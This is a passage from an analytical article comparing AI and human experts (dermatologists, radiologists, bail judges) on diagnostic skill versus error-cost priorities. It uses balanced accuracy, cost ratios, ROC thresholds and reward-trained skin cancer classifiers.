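The average physician missed more cancers than the image-only model and raised nearly six times as many false alarms, so the model's result is better however the two errors are weighted. The physicians' specificity was 65%, which with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 implies a sensitivity of about 65%, below the model's 70%. McNulty explains the physicians' low specificity as caution, meaning that they accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) goes further and describes physicians in general as more sensitive than the AI, which the published averages do not support for the image-only model.

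A lower threshold would not close the gap. The model's AUC was 0.91, and the AUC of the physicians' combined judgement was 0.78. If the model's signals for benign and malignant lesions are normally distributed with equal spread, its AUC implies that it could have caught about 93% of the cancers at the physicians' specificity of 65%. The model was more skilled than the physicians on these images, though many of the physicians were beginners.

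The physicians' results are also hard to interpret because the physicians averaged 65.9% accuracy when choosing among nine diagnoses and about 65% when classifying lesions as benign or malignant. A correct diagnosis also gives the correct classification, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Either nearly all their wrong diagnoses also put the lesion in the wrong category, or they judged malignancy separately, perhaps with a biopsy in mind.

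### The cost ratio implied by balanced accuracy

The experts were more sensitive than the model but had lower balanced accuracy. Whether their results were better depends on how heavily missed cases are weighted relative to false positives, and balanced accuracy already sets that weighting by counting sensitivity and specificity equally.

Suppose a test contains P malignant lesions and N benign ones, and a decision-maker misses FN of the first and raises FP false alarms on the second. Then

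balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ × (FN/P + FP/N).

Multiplying the part in brackets by N gives FP + (N/P) × FN, so each miss counts N/P times as much as a false alarm. The cost ratio r implied by balanced accuracy is therefore N/P, the number of benign lesions per malignant one. If half the lesions are malignant, the ratio is 1 and balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy. The matching decision threshold, 1/(1 + r), equals the prevalence. Someone maximizing balanced accuracy would flag every lesion whose probability of malignancy is above the prevalence, regardless of how much a missed cancer harms the patient.

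A prevalence of 5% is fairly realistic. The predictive values in *Dermoscopy improves accuracy of primary care physicians to triage lesions* imply that about 6% of the cases in that trial called for referral. At 5%, ranking by balanced accuracy is the same as ranking by total errors with each miss counted as 19 false alarms. The model has the higher balanced accuracy, so it does better than the experts at that weighting. The experts miss fewer cancers, so giving misses more weight moves the comparison in their favour. Their judgements could therefore be better than the model's only for someone who thinks a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

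The abstract gives no sensitivity or specificity for the experts, so the exact break-even point is unknown. The table uses an invented expert with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity, figures that fit what the researchers reported. It shows 1,000 lesions, 50 of them malignant.

| | PanDerm, image only | All physicians | Invented expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (of 50) | 15 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
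| False alarms (of 950) | 57 | 332.5 | 237.5 |
| Cost at one to one | 72 | 350 | 245 |
| Cost at ten to one | 207 | 507.5 | 312.5 |
| Cost at 19 to one | 342 | 665 | 380 |
| Cost at 50 to one | 807 | 1,207.5 | 612.5 |

This expert overtakes the model at about 24 to one. Many people would accept 24 unnecessary biopsies to avoid missing one melanoma, but "malignant" here also includes basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, so a lower ratio seems right for those. Without the experts' operating points, we also can't tell whether they would still do better if the model ran at a lower threshold.

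The results may not carry over to other patients and doctors. McNulty reports that most of the physicians were French and most of the patients were of European origin, with few darker skin types. The physicians and the AI judged still images, and, as in the earlier reader studies, no patient's health depended on the answers. The researchers think that PanDerm did worse with photographs because it had trained on close-ups, while many of the test photographs were taken from farther away. Both versions also seemed to miss cancers on the hands and feet especially often, perhaps because public training collections contain few of them.

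### An algorithm more cautious than the dermatologists

In a study at eight German university hospitals, an algorithm was more sensitive to melanoma than the dermatologists were. Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested ADAE ("All Data Are Ext"), an open-source algorithm that had won a melanoma contest in 2020, and reported the results in *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*. Dermatologists examined patients in person, recorded a diagnosis for each suspicious lesion and photographed it six times for the algorithm. Pathologists then made the final diagnosis. The researchers used one hospital's lesions to set the algorithm's threshold and those from the other seven for the test.

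| | ADAE | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed (of 653) | 51 | 174 |
| False alarms (of 918) | 300 | 158 |
| Sensitivity | 92.2% | 73.4% |
| Specificity | 67.3% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.781 |

In this test, the dermatologists had higher plain accuracy. The algorithm found 123 more melanomas but also raised 142 more false alarms, so its results are better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 1.15 times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy treats a miss as 918/653, or 1.4, times as bad here, so the algorithm scores higher on that measure.

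If prevalence were 5% and the sensitivities and specificities stayed the same, the break-even ratio would change to about 16. At a ratio of ten to one, the dermatologists' weighted errors would total 297 per 1,000 lesions and the algorithm's 350. Balanced accuracy would still favour the algorithm, because the ratio implied by balanced accuracy would rise from 1.4 to 19, even though nothing would have changed for any individual patient.

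These dermatologists had already exercised caution about melanoma when they decided what to remove. They had suspected melanoma in every lesion in the study and cut it out, including the 174 melanomas they recorded as something else. The study measured their best guess after that decision. They evidently had a good idea of which guesses were unreliable. When they rated their confidence in a diagnosis as 1 out of 5, their balanced accuracy was 0.508, close to chance. At a confidence of 5 it was 0.899, well above the algorithm's 0.820 on the same lesions.

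The algorithm's caution also reflected the threshold that Heinlein and colleagues chose. They set it to exceed 85% sensitivity at the eighth hospital, and sensitivity reached 92% at the others. A stricter threshold would have made the algorithm more specific than the dermatologists. Under the usual assumption that signals are normally distributed, it would have caught about 82% of the melanomas at the dermatologists' specificity, compared with their 73%, so it seems to have been more skilled at this particular question. On the palms and soles, however, its balanced accuracy was 0.649, compared with the dermatologists' 0.798, which is consistent with PanDerm's weakness on hands and feet.

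Heinlein and colleagues suggest that physicians and AI would do better together, since at least one of them was right about 95.4% of the melanomas and 90.7% of the other lesions. No simple rule for combining them achieves both figures. Flagging a lesion when either one does would catch 95.4% of the melanomas but lower specificity to 59.4%. Flagging it only when both do would raise specificity to 90.7% but lower sensitivity to 70.1%.

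### Reviews of the wider evidence

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a review published in March 2026 by Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, covers 11 studies that gathered their cases as patients came in. On average, dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of about 75%, while AI systems had 80.9% and 75.6%. Thresholds varied widely, with dermatologists' sensitivity ranging from 42% to 97%.

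Three of the studies, led by MacLellan, Menzies and Winkler, compared AI with dermatologists on the same lesions. In each, the AI was more specific and the dermatologists were more sensitive. Where a study tested two AI systems, the table shows the more sensitive one. For Menzies's study, it shows the experienced dermatologists.

| Study | Dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity | AI's sensitivity and specificity | Dermatologists' extra false alarms per extra melanoma |
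|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan, 2021 | 96.6%, 29.3% | 88.1%, 78.8% | 15 |
| Menzies, 2023 | 61.8%, 85.5% | 50.9%, 94.0% | 1.7 |
| Winkler, 2023 | 84.2%, 72.1% | 81.6%, 88.9% | 32 |

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues attribute the pattern to dermatologists' tendency to recommend a biopsy when unsure. That explanation is plausible for MacLellan's study, which scored dermatologists' decisions about removing lesions, but weaker for Winkler's, where the difference in sensitivity was one melanoma out of 38. The three studies had 152 melanomas between them. ADAE, the largest counterexample, had 653, but the review left them out of its AI results because the researchers had run the algorithm after collecting the images.

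An older and broader review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024), found AI slightly ahead of expert dermatologists in both sensitivity (86.3% versus 84.2%) and specificity (78.4% versus 74.4%). Generalists were much less sensitive than the AI (64.6% versus 92.5%) but more specific (72.8% versus 66.5%).

Doctors with less training are not always the ones who flag too much. According to the oncology news site JNCCN 360, primary care physicians diagnosing melanoma with dermoscopy had 49.5% sensitivity and 91.3% specificity, inexperienced dermatologists had 78.0% and 69.5%, and experienced dermatologists had 85.7% and 81.3%. By the signal detection formulas, the primary care physicians and the inexperienced dermatologists have nearly the same skill, with a d′ of 1.35 and 1.28, but the primary care physicians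 are more reluctant to flag a lesion, with a c of 0.69 compared with −0.13. The experienced dermatologists are about as ready to flag a lesion as the inexperienced ones but are more skilled, with a d′ of 1.96.

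## Training a skin cancer classifier on dermatologists' own error costs

Researchers can also build how serious each kind of error is into an algorithm before anyone compares it with a doctor. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) asked dermatologists to rate the seriousness of each kind of mistake with a number. They then compared a classifier trained in the usual way with a second model trained to act on those numbers.

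### A good score with 66 melanomas misdiagnosed

The researchers trained the first model on 10,015 images to give a probability for each of seven diagnoses. Two were cancers (melanoma and basal cell carcinoma), one was a precancerous group that includes actinic keratosis, and four were harmless, the most common being moles. They tested the model on 1,511 images from a 2018 competition. Its accuracy, calculated separately for each diagnosis and then averaged, was 77.8%.

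Barata and colleagues say that result was better than experts had achieved on the same benchmark. The competition had compared algorithms with 511 human readers. According to Du‐Harpur and colleagues, these included trainees and general practitioners as well as dermatologists. But the model correctly identified only 105 of the 171 melanomas (61.4%).

Like balanced accuracy, this average gives every class the same weight. The test had 171 melanomas but only 35 vascular lesions, which are harmless, so misclassifying one vascular lesion lowers the score as much as misclassifying 4.9 melanomas. The researchers had also trained the model to do well on this kind of average.

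A doctor who removed every lesion that the model rated as more than 50% likely to be malignant would have removed 117 of the 171 melanomas, including some of the 66 that the model misdiagnosed, and left the other 54 in place.

### The reward table

Three expert dermatologists, who all co-wrote the paper, agreed in advance on a table of rewards and penalties. Each row is a true diagnosis, each column is a diagnosis the model might give, and each entry is the reward or penalty for that combination. The entries depended on the type of cancer. Barata and colleagues argue that missing a melanoma should carry a higher penalty than missing other skin cancers because melanoma has the highest mortality.

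Plain accuracy corresponds to a table with 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. The smaller table below uses invented numbers to show what happens when the values vary more.

| True diagnosis | Model answers melanoma | Model answers basal cell carcinoma | Model answers mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | +5 | −1 | −10 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | −1 | +3 | −5 |
| Mole | −2 | −2 | +1 |

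The expected reward of an answer is the sum, over all the possible true diagnoses, of the probability of each one times the table's entry for it. Suppose a lesion has a 25% chance of being a melanoma, a 5% chance of being a basal cell carcinoma and a 70% chance of being a mole. The expected reward for answering "melanoma" is

0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.70 × (−2) = −0.20.

For "basal cell carcinoma" it is −1.50, and for "mole" it is −2.05. "Melanoma" is therefore the best answer, although the lesion is most likely a mole. If melanoma and mole were the only possibilities, calling a melanoma a mole would score 15 points less than the right answer, and the reverse mistake would score 3 points less. The first penalty is five times the second, so the decision threshold is a melanoma probability of about 17%.

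The second model used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. For each image, it received the first model's seven probabilities and the features the first model had extracted from the image. A small neural network used these to estimate the expected reward for each of the seven diagnoses. During training, the model usually gave the diagnosis with the highest estimate, but about a fifth of the time it chose one at random. It then received a reward from the table, which the network used to correct its estimates.

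If the first model's probabilities were reliable, the sum above would be enough to apply the table without a second model. But the first model's training gave extra weight to rare classes, which tends to make a model overestimate how likely they are. A second model can learn to correct such distortions, and it can also use information in the image features that the probabilities leave out.

### More cancers found and more errors in total

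The same 1,511 images gave these results:

| | First model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas named correctly (of 171) | 105 (61.4%) | 136 (79.5%) |
| Basal cell carcinomas named correctly (of 93) | 74 (79.6%) | 81 (87.1%) |
| Average accuracy over seven classes | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Wrong diagnoses (of 1,511) | 298 | 333 |
| Plain accuracy | 80.3% | 78.0% |

The reward-trained model named 38 more cancers correctly but made 35 more errors overall, so it must have made 73 more errors on the other 1,247 lesions. That is about 1.9 additional errors for each extra cancer named correctly, on this mix of lesions. Plain accuracy would have favored the first model, which misdiagnosed 31 more melanomas. The reward-trained model's gain in melanomas came mainly from lesions that the first model had called moles.

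Barata and colleagues also report that reward training made the model less overconfident. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when a model puts all its probability on one diagnosis and 2.8 bits when it divides it equally among seven. Median entropy rose from 1.13 to 1.81 bits for wrong diagnoses, but it rose more for all images, from 0.30 to 1.46 bits. The reward-trained model was less certain in general, and it isn't clear that its uncertainty is a better warning of a mistake than the first model's.

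### Dermatologists with each model's help

The researchers then asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images online, first alone and then with the probabilities from one of the two models. The dermatologists also chose whether to dismiss each lesion, monitor it, treat it locally or cut it out. Each batch of ten images contained two melanomas, three moles and one example of each of the other diagnoses.

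| | No support | With the first model | With the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas diagnosed correctly | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management decision | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best management decision, melanomas only | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

The reward-trained model's advantage is clearest for melanoma, where the 95% confidence intervals for the dermatologists' sensitivity do not overlap (61.3–77.0% with the first model and 77.7–89.0% with the reward-trained one). For all diagnoses together, the intervals for the improvements with each model overlap.

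Without help, the dermatologists removed 70.1% of the melanomas but diagnosed only 62.4% as melanoma, so they must have removed some that they had diagnosed as something else. When a lesion was harmless, however, dismissing it always counted as the best management decision, and a dermatologist who preferred to look at a doubtful mole again later got no credit.

The images included two melanomas for every three moles, which favoured a model that leans toward melanoma. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, which introduced PanDerm, used the same mix in its own reader study. Barata and colleagues also didn't show the dermatologists a version of the first model with its threshold adjusted, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning in particular helped them or whether any model that gave more weight to melanoma would have helped as much.

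### Adjusting the threshold instead

Barata and colleagues did test threshold adjustment on models working without dermatologists. They asked 12 experienced dermatologists for a reward table and a set of thresholds, and ten gave complete answers. The researchers used the rewards to train new models and applied the thresholds to the first model's probabilities. The baseline was a naive rule that followed the first model's most likely diagnosis.

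In the simplest scenario, the only choices were to dismiss a lesion or cut it out, and precancerous lesions counted as malignant. The naive rule removed 78.2% of the malignant lesions, compared with 88.9% using the experts' thresholds and 88.0% after retraining with their rewards. For melanoma alone, the figures were 68.4%, 85.4% and 82.5%, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance (P = 0.11). Adjusting the threshold therefore worked about as well as retraining and took far less effort.

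The second scenario added local therapy, which is the best treatment for actinic keratosis. Here the threshold method checked the diagnoses in order of danger, starting with whether the probability of melanoma was above the threshold for removal, then the total probability of malignancy, and finally basal cell carcinoma and the precancerous lesions. It mismanaged about 16 of the 307 malignant lesions (5.2%), compared with 41 (13.4%) for the reward-trained model and 67 (21.8%) for the naive rule. These percentages leave out harmless lesions, and a method can lower them by treating more harmless lesions, so they don't establish which method had the lower total weighted error, but they do make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning was necessary.

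### Patients with many moles

The reward-trained model did better in the third scenario, with high-risk patients under long-term observation. The 524 patients had 7,375 lesions, of which only 55 were melanomas, all at a very early stage. The model for this scenario considered all of a patient's lesions together and could choose monitoring as well as removal or dismissal.

| | Melanomas removed (of 55) | Patients losing more than three benign lesions (of 524) |
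|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained model | 34 | 23 |

Compared with the lowest thresholds, the reward-trained model's recommendations would have led to more melanomas being removed and far fewer patients having repeated unnecessary surgery. Another 11 melanomas would have been monitored, which the experts considered acceptable because these melanomas were slow-growing.

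The model would also have monitored 3,045 of the benign lesions (41.6%). That is nearly six per patient and about 277 for each melanoma it monitored. But the patients' own dermatologists had selected all of the benign lesions for monitoring, so the model would have monitored fewer than they did.

Reinforcement learning may not explain all of this result. The researchers trained this version on other patients from the same collection, while the threshold method used a classifier trained on a different set of images. This version also compared each lesion with the average of the patient's other lesions. Doctors do something similar when they look for the mole that doesn't match the rest, but a classifier that processes one image at a time can't. A fairer test would give the threshold method the same training images and lesion comparison.

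### Whose costs to use

The experts disagreed enough to change the results substantially. In the third scenario, with the same classifier, moving from the median thresholds to the lowest ones nearly doubled the number of melanomas removed, but it also raised the number of patients losing more than three benign lesions from 13 to 98. If the confidence intervals in the first scenario describe variation across the ten experts' thresholds, they imply that melanoma sensitivity had a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with a total gain of 17 points over the naive rule.

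Patients did not help set any of these numbers. Peter Soyer, one of the dermatologists who supplied them, said in the University of Queensland's *Training AI for better skin cancer diagnosis* (2023) that reward tables embed the preferences of both patients and clinicians. The paper, however, lists the absence of patients' preferences as a limitation, and its authors hope that doctors and patients will write such tables together.

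Other researchers have set error costs without asking either group. *CS-AF* (2020) used two cost tables for eight types of lesion, one that penalized errors on cancers most and one that penalized errors on benign lesions most. The researchers wrote the tables themselves, using the medical literature to judge how serious each disease is. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) took its costs from US billing codes. Checking a suspected basal cell carcinoma, for example, costs about $241, made up of $75.15 for a visit, $95.53 for a biopsy and $70.14 for laboratory work. These figures measure what an insurer pays to follow up a suspicion, but no billing code covers the harm of missing a cancer.

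Surveys can ask people directly how they weigh errors, but the answers are easy to misread. In *Risk-based innovations in cancer screening and diagnosis* (2025), Dennison, Morris and colleagues had 1,202 UK adults choose between imaginary tests for cancer risk. Participants would give up one point of sensitivity for 1.4 points of specificity when testing people without symptoms, and for 1.7 points when testing people with symptoms. At a prevalence of 5%, there are 19 people without cancer for each one with it, so the first answer would imply a cost ratio of 19 × 1.4, or about 27. But the survey described both errors as a number out of every 100 people tested. Read literally, the answer means that participants thought underestimating one person's risk was only 1.4 times as bad as overestimating another's.

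It's unlikely that many participants had either ratio in mind. Most found the choices difficult, and they typically spent 15 seconds on the background information. The errors in the survey also involved being told the wrong level of risk, which is less serious than having a cancer missed.

A tuberculosis study used a question that is easier to convert into a cost ratio. *Patient experiences of tuberculosis treatment deferral after a trace Xpert Ultra result* offered 847 people a choice between a test that finds every case but raises some false alarms and one that finds half the cases and raises none. In the first version of the question, half of the sensitive test's positive results were wrong. For every 100 people with tuberculosis, that test would miss 50 fewer cases than the other but raise 100 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than twice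 as bad as a false alarm. In the second version, 83% of its positive results were wrong, which raises the break-even ratio to about 10.

In the first version, 503 people chose the sensitive test, and in the second, 383 did. Taken at face value, these choices mean that about 59% of the participants put the cost ratio above 2 and about 45% put it above 10, so a single average ratio would suit few of them. In the first version, people recruited in the community were also more likely to choose the sensitive test (70%) than those recruited at health facilities (51%).

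Many surveys about diagnostic AI can't provide a ratio. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians about AI that was more accurate than 75%, 85%, 95% or all radiologists. Participants didn't need to understand sensitivity and specificity, but this wording also removed the choice between the two errors. Anvery, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum thresholds deemed acceptable by patients and physicians for sensitivity and specificity*, asked both groups what minimums they would accept for skin cancer apps. Minimums are useful to a regulator, but they don't show how much of one measure a person would give up to improve the other.

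When patients and doctors disagree, someone also has to decide how much each group's view counts. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, propose a model that uses a single adjustable weight to combine a score based on the community's view with one based on physicians'. In simulations, the weight moved toward physicians when the community's feedback was noisy, and toward the community when physicians' feedback was biased. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable data, but it doesn't settle who should decide when both groups are clear about what they want.

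Patients differ, so methods that can change the costs at the time of the decision are useful in practice. A doctor can lower a threshold for one worried patient and raise it for another, while the reward-trained model would need retraining. Users might be able to adjust a language model in a similar way by stating the costs in words. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tests this in emergency triage by putting a cost ratio in the prompt and checking whether the model's decisions move along its ROC curve to the matching threshold. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly requires a model's threshold to move in the right direction and by the right amount. A model that became more cautious whenever a prompt mentioned danger would fail, because it would be reacting to the wording rather than the size of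 the costs.

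## Radiologists and bail judges: separating skill from priorities

The dermatologists who worked with Barata and colleagues wrote down how they weighed errors before anyone scored their answers. Few experts do this, so researchers who suspect that priorities explain a low score usually have to infer those priorities from the experts' decisions. This is possible because a difference in priorities produces only certain patterns of error. For example, a difference in caution can't explain why one expert both misses more cases and raises more false alarms than another.

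In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing*, three radiologists looked for tuberculosis in chest scans, 55 of them from patients who had it. The radiologist with 22 years' experience missed 9 cases and cleared 63% of the patients without the disease, while the one with eight years' experience missed 15 and cleared 82%. Those two may have had different priorities. But the radiologist with 15 years' experience missed 17 cases and cleared 74%, which is worse on both counts than the one with eight years' experience under any weighting of the two errors. The difference in misses is only two cases, however, and could easily be due to chance. A convincing test needs far more patients, and each expert has to see a similar mix of them.

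### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan and colleagues had such data from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Its emergency departments took about 5.5 million chest X-rays between 1999 and 2015, and the researchers analysed 4,663,840 of them, read by 3,199 radiologists. Each X-ray typically went to whichever radiologist was on call, so radiologists working in the same place at the same time should have seen similar patients.

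The researchers calculated a diagnosis rate and a miss rate for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of the radiologist's patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share of all the radiologist's patients who were not diagnosed at that visit but were diagnosed within the next 10 days. The researchers couldn't count false alarms directly, because after a patient has taken antibiotics, doctors often can't tell whether she had pneumonia.

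If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients would miss fewer cases. Suppose one radiologist diagnoses it in 100 more patients than an equally skilled colleague with the same caseload. She misses one fewer case for each of those 100 patients who has pneumonia, and diagnosing the others doesn't change her number of misses. She must therefore miss between 0 and 100 fewer cases than her colleague.

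In the data, radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more cases, sending home about 29 more people with untreated pneumonia for every 100 extra diagnoses. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, this would mean that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with it. Chan and colleagues call that conclusion nonsensical and infer that radiologists with high diagnosis rates are generally less skilled.

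Another possible explanation is that some radiologists saw sicker patients, which would raise both their diagnosis rates and their miss rates. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders, including age, previous illnesses, temperature and blood counts. Across all 104 hospital groups, these characteristics alone would predict about 10 extra misses for every 100 extra diagnoses, so patients were not assigned perfectly at random. But the figure of 29 already adjusts for these differences. In the 44 groups where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, the characteristics predicted only 2 extra misses, and the adjusted figure rose to 34. The adjusted figure also stayed well above zero in all 1,024 combinations of controls that the researchers tried. Sicker patients are therefore an unlikely explanation, unless they were sicker in ways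 these records didn't capture.

### How decisions reveal a cost ratio

The miss and diagnosis rates show that skill differs, but estimating how heavily each radiologist weighs a miss requires a model. In Chan and colleagues' model, patients have a hidden, normally distributed level of disease, and those above a certain level have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a noisy signal of that level and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is above her threshold. Her skill is the correlation between the signal and the true level, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect information. She chooses the threshold that minimizes the expected weighted sum of her errors, given her skill and how heavily she weighs a miss relative to a false alarm.

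The cost ratio then follows from where she stops on her ROC curve. Let S be the prevalence and m the slope of the curve at her operating point. If she lowers her threshold slightly, so that her false-alarm rate rises by a small amount d, her sensitivity rises by m × d. Per patient examined, that adds (1 − S) × d false alarms and removes S × m × d misses. If she has chosen the threshold that suits her costs, the gain and the loss are equal at that point:

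r × S × m × d = (1 − S) × d, and therefore r = (1 − S) / (S × m).

Chan and colleagues estimate a prevalence of 5.1%, after excluding the third of X-rays that doctors had apparently ordered for other reasons, such as a broken rib. For a radiologist with a cost ratio of 6.71, the slope would be about 2.8. She keeps lowering her threshold as long as each additional percentage point of false alarms adds at least 2.8 points of sensitivity. The same calculation would work for any decision-maker with a known curve and operating point, including a language model.

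| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (correlation with true level of disease) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Cost ratio | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |
| Implied decision threshold | 15.2% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

Each row ranks radiologists separately, so a column doesn't describe any one radiologist. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, the 2022 version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has the same estimates of skill and cost.

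Emergency clinicians describe similar priorities. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one told interviewers that "we treat a lot of things empirically to cover in case it is pneumonia".

As with the 1,000 lesions, someone who never diagnosed pneumonia would score higher on plain accuracy than the radiologists. By the model's estimates, radiologists miss about 10 of the 51 pneumonia cases in every 1,000 patients and raise about 65 false alarms. That makes about 75 errors, compared with 51 for someone who never diagnosed it. But if misses and false alarms are weighted as the average radiologist weights them, never diagnosing pneumonia gives an error total about 2.6 times as high as the radiologists'.

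Chan and colleagues then used the model to simulate what would happen if all radiologists were equally skilled. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. When they instead gave all radiologists the same priorities, meaning the same weight on a missed case relative to a false alarm, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29% and variation in miss rates hardly changed.

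### Why a less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients

The table applies the model's formula for the best threshold to three hypothetical radiologists who all treat a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. They differ only in skill, and each examines 1,000 patients, 51 of whom have pneumonia.

| Skill | Patients diagnosed | Cases missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
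| 0.76 | 118 | 15 | 82 | 185 |
| 0.85 | 110 | 10 | 69 | 137 |
| 0.93 | 95 | 5 | 49 | 85 |

The least skilled radiologist diagnoses 23 more patients than the most skilled one and still misses 10 more cases. The same pattern appears in the hospital data. All three radiologists diagnose pneumonia at the same threshold, a 13% probability. After seeing a mildly suspicious X-ray, the most skilled radiologist can conclude that pneumonia is very unlikely, but the least skilled one remains unsure, so more of her patients stay above 13%. In *Missed diagnoses*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Gentzkow says that leaving out treatments and tests often takes the most skill.

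This does not hold at very low levels of skill. If a radiologist's signal carried almost no information, no X-ray could raise the probability of such a rare disease to 13%, and her best policy would be to diagnose nobody. Most radiologists in the data seem to be well above that level.

A hospital that looked only at diagnosis rates might tell the least skilled radiologist to diagnose as few patients as her most skilled colleague does. She would then raise about 20 fewer false alarms but miss about 3.4 more cases. If each miss counts as much as 6.71 false alarms, the extra misses are equivalent to about 22 false alarms, so the instruction would do slightly more harm than good.

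Chan and colleagues reached a similar result when they simulated policies for all the radiologists. They measured each policy's effect as a share of the gap between current results and results with no errors. A single fixed threshold would widen the gap by 0.2%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Thresholds tailored to each radiologist's skill would close only 0.4% of it. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill would close 5.9%, and having two radiologists read every X-ray and combine their signals would close up to 35%. That last figure assumes that the two make independent mistakes, which is optimistic when they are looking at the same image.

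### How firm the estimates are

The finding that radiologists differ in skill requires few assumptions beyond comparable patients. It holds for any prevalence, because a radiologist who diagnoses more patients than another but also misses more cases must have more false alarms. She catches fewer cases, so her extra diagnoses must be of healthy people.

The cost ratio is much less certain. Its standard error is 1.69, which makes anything from about 3.4 to 10 plausible and puts the threshold between 9% and 23%. The ratio also depends on the shape of the ROC curve, which determines the slope at each radiologist's operating point. Each radiologist has only one such point, too few to measure a slope, so the slope comes entirely from the assumption that signals are normally distributed. The prevalence estimate of 5.1% comes from the same assumption, and the data alone are consistent with a prevalence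 from 1.5% to 7.4%.

Chan and colleagues also had to allow for pneumonia that developed after the X-ray, because these cases look like misses in the records. They estimate that this happened to 2.6% of the patients who were at risk but did not yet have pneumonia. When the researchers subtracted these cases, 597 radiologists had a sensitivity above 100%, which the researchers capped. Many of these radiologists probably had too few patients for a reliable miss rate, which is one reason to trust the overall pattern more than any individual estimate. Patients who went to a hospital outside the veterans' system with pneumonia would not appear as misses. The results were similar when the researchers included only frequent users of the system, and when they counted only misses that led to a hospital admission.

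Even a perfectly measured cost ratio might not reflect a radiologist's priorities. The researchers assume she knows her own skill. If she overestimates it, she will set the wrong threshold for her costs, and they will attribute the error to her priorities. Fear of a lawsuit would have a similar effect. The figure of 6.71 describes how radiologists act on average, and doesn't show whether they should weigh misses that heavily.

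### Bail judges and an algorithm in New York

Bail judges face a similar problem. After an arrest, a judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicted this from the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. The data covered about 758,000 defendants. Here, a miss is releasing someone who fails to appear, and a false alarm is jailing someone who would have come back.

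Jailed defendants can't miss a court date, so nobody knows which of them would have done so if released. If the algorithm recommends releasing someone a judge jailed, there is no outcome to check the recommendation against. The judge may also have had a good reason that isn't in the file, such as the defendant's behaviour in the courtroom. In that case, released defendants with similar files would be a poor guide to what the jailed defendant would have done.

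Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by relying on the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others, although the courts assign them similar defendants. They started with the people the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all known. The algorithm then chose which of these people to jail, riskiest first, until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. This procedure doesn't require outcomes for anyone the lenient judges jailed. The algorithm prevented more failures to appear in court than the stricter judges had, while jailing the same number of people.

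The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation that applied the algorithm to all the defendants. The algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear. These figures are less reliable than the comparison with the lenient judges because the researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from released defendants with similar files. Still, the algorithm did better than the judges in both analyses.

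A different cost ratio can't account for the 24.7%. When the number of people in jail stays the same, each additional defendant the algorithm correctly jails replaces one who would have come back to court, so misses and false alarms fall together.

The judges' decisions also suggest that they rank defendants poorly, rather than only disagreeing about where to draw the line. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Stricter judges jailed additional people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Chan and colleagues describe the same result for lenient judges, whose extra releases led to about as much additional crime as if they had picked the people at random.

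### Omitted payoff bias

A judge might still have good reasons to release a defendant who is likely to miss a court date and jail one who will probably appear. The first may be harmless, while the second might attack someone before the trial. Kleinberg and colleagues call it omitted payoff bias when a decision-maker is mistakenly scored on one outcome while she is also pursuing others. Changing the cost ratio may not correct this bias, because a judge with other goals might rank defendants differently, and then no adjustment of a single risk threshold would reproduce her decisions.

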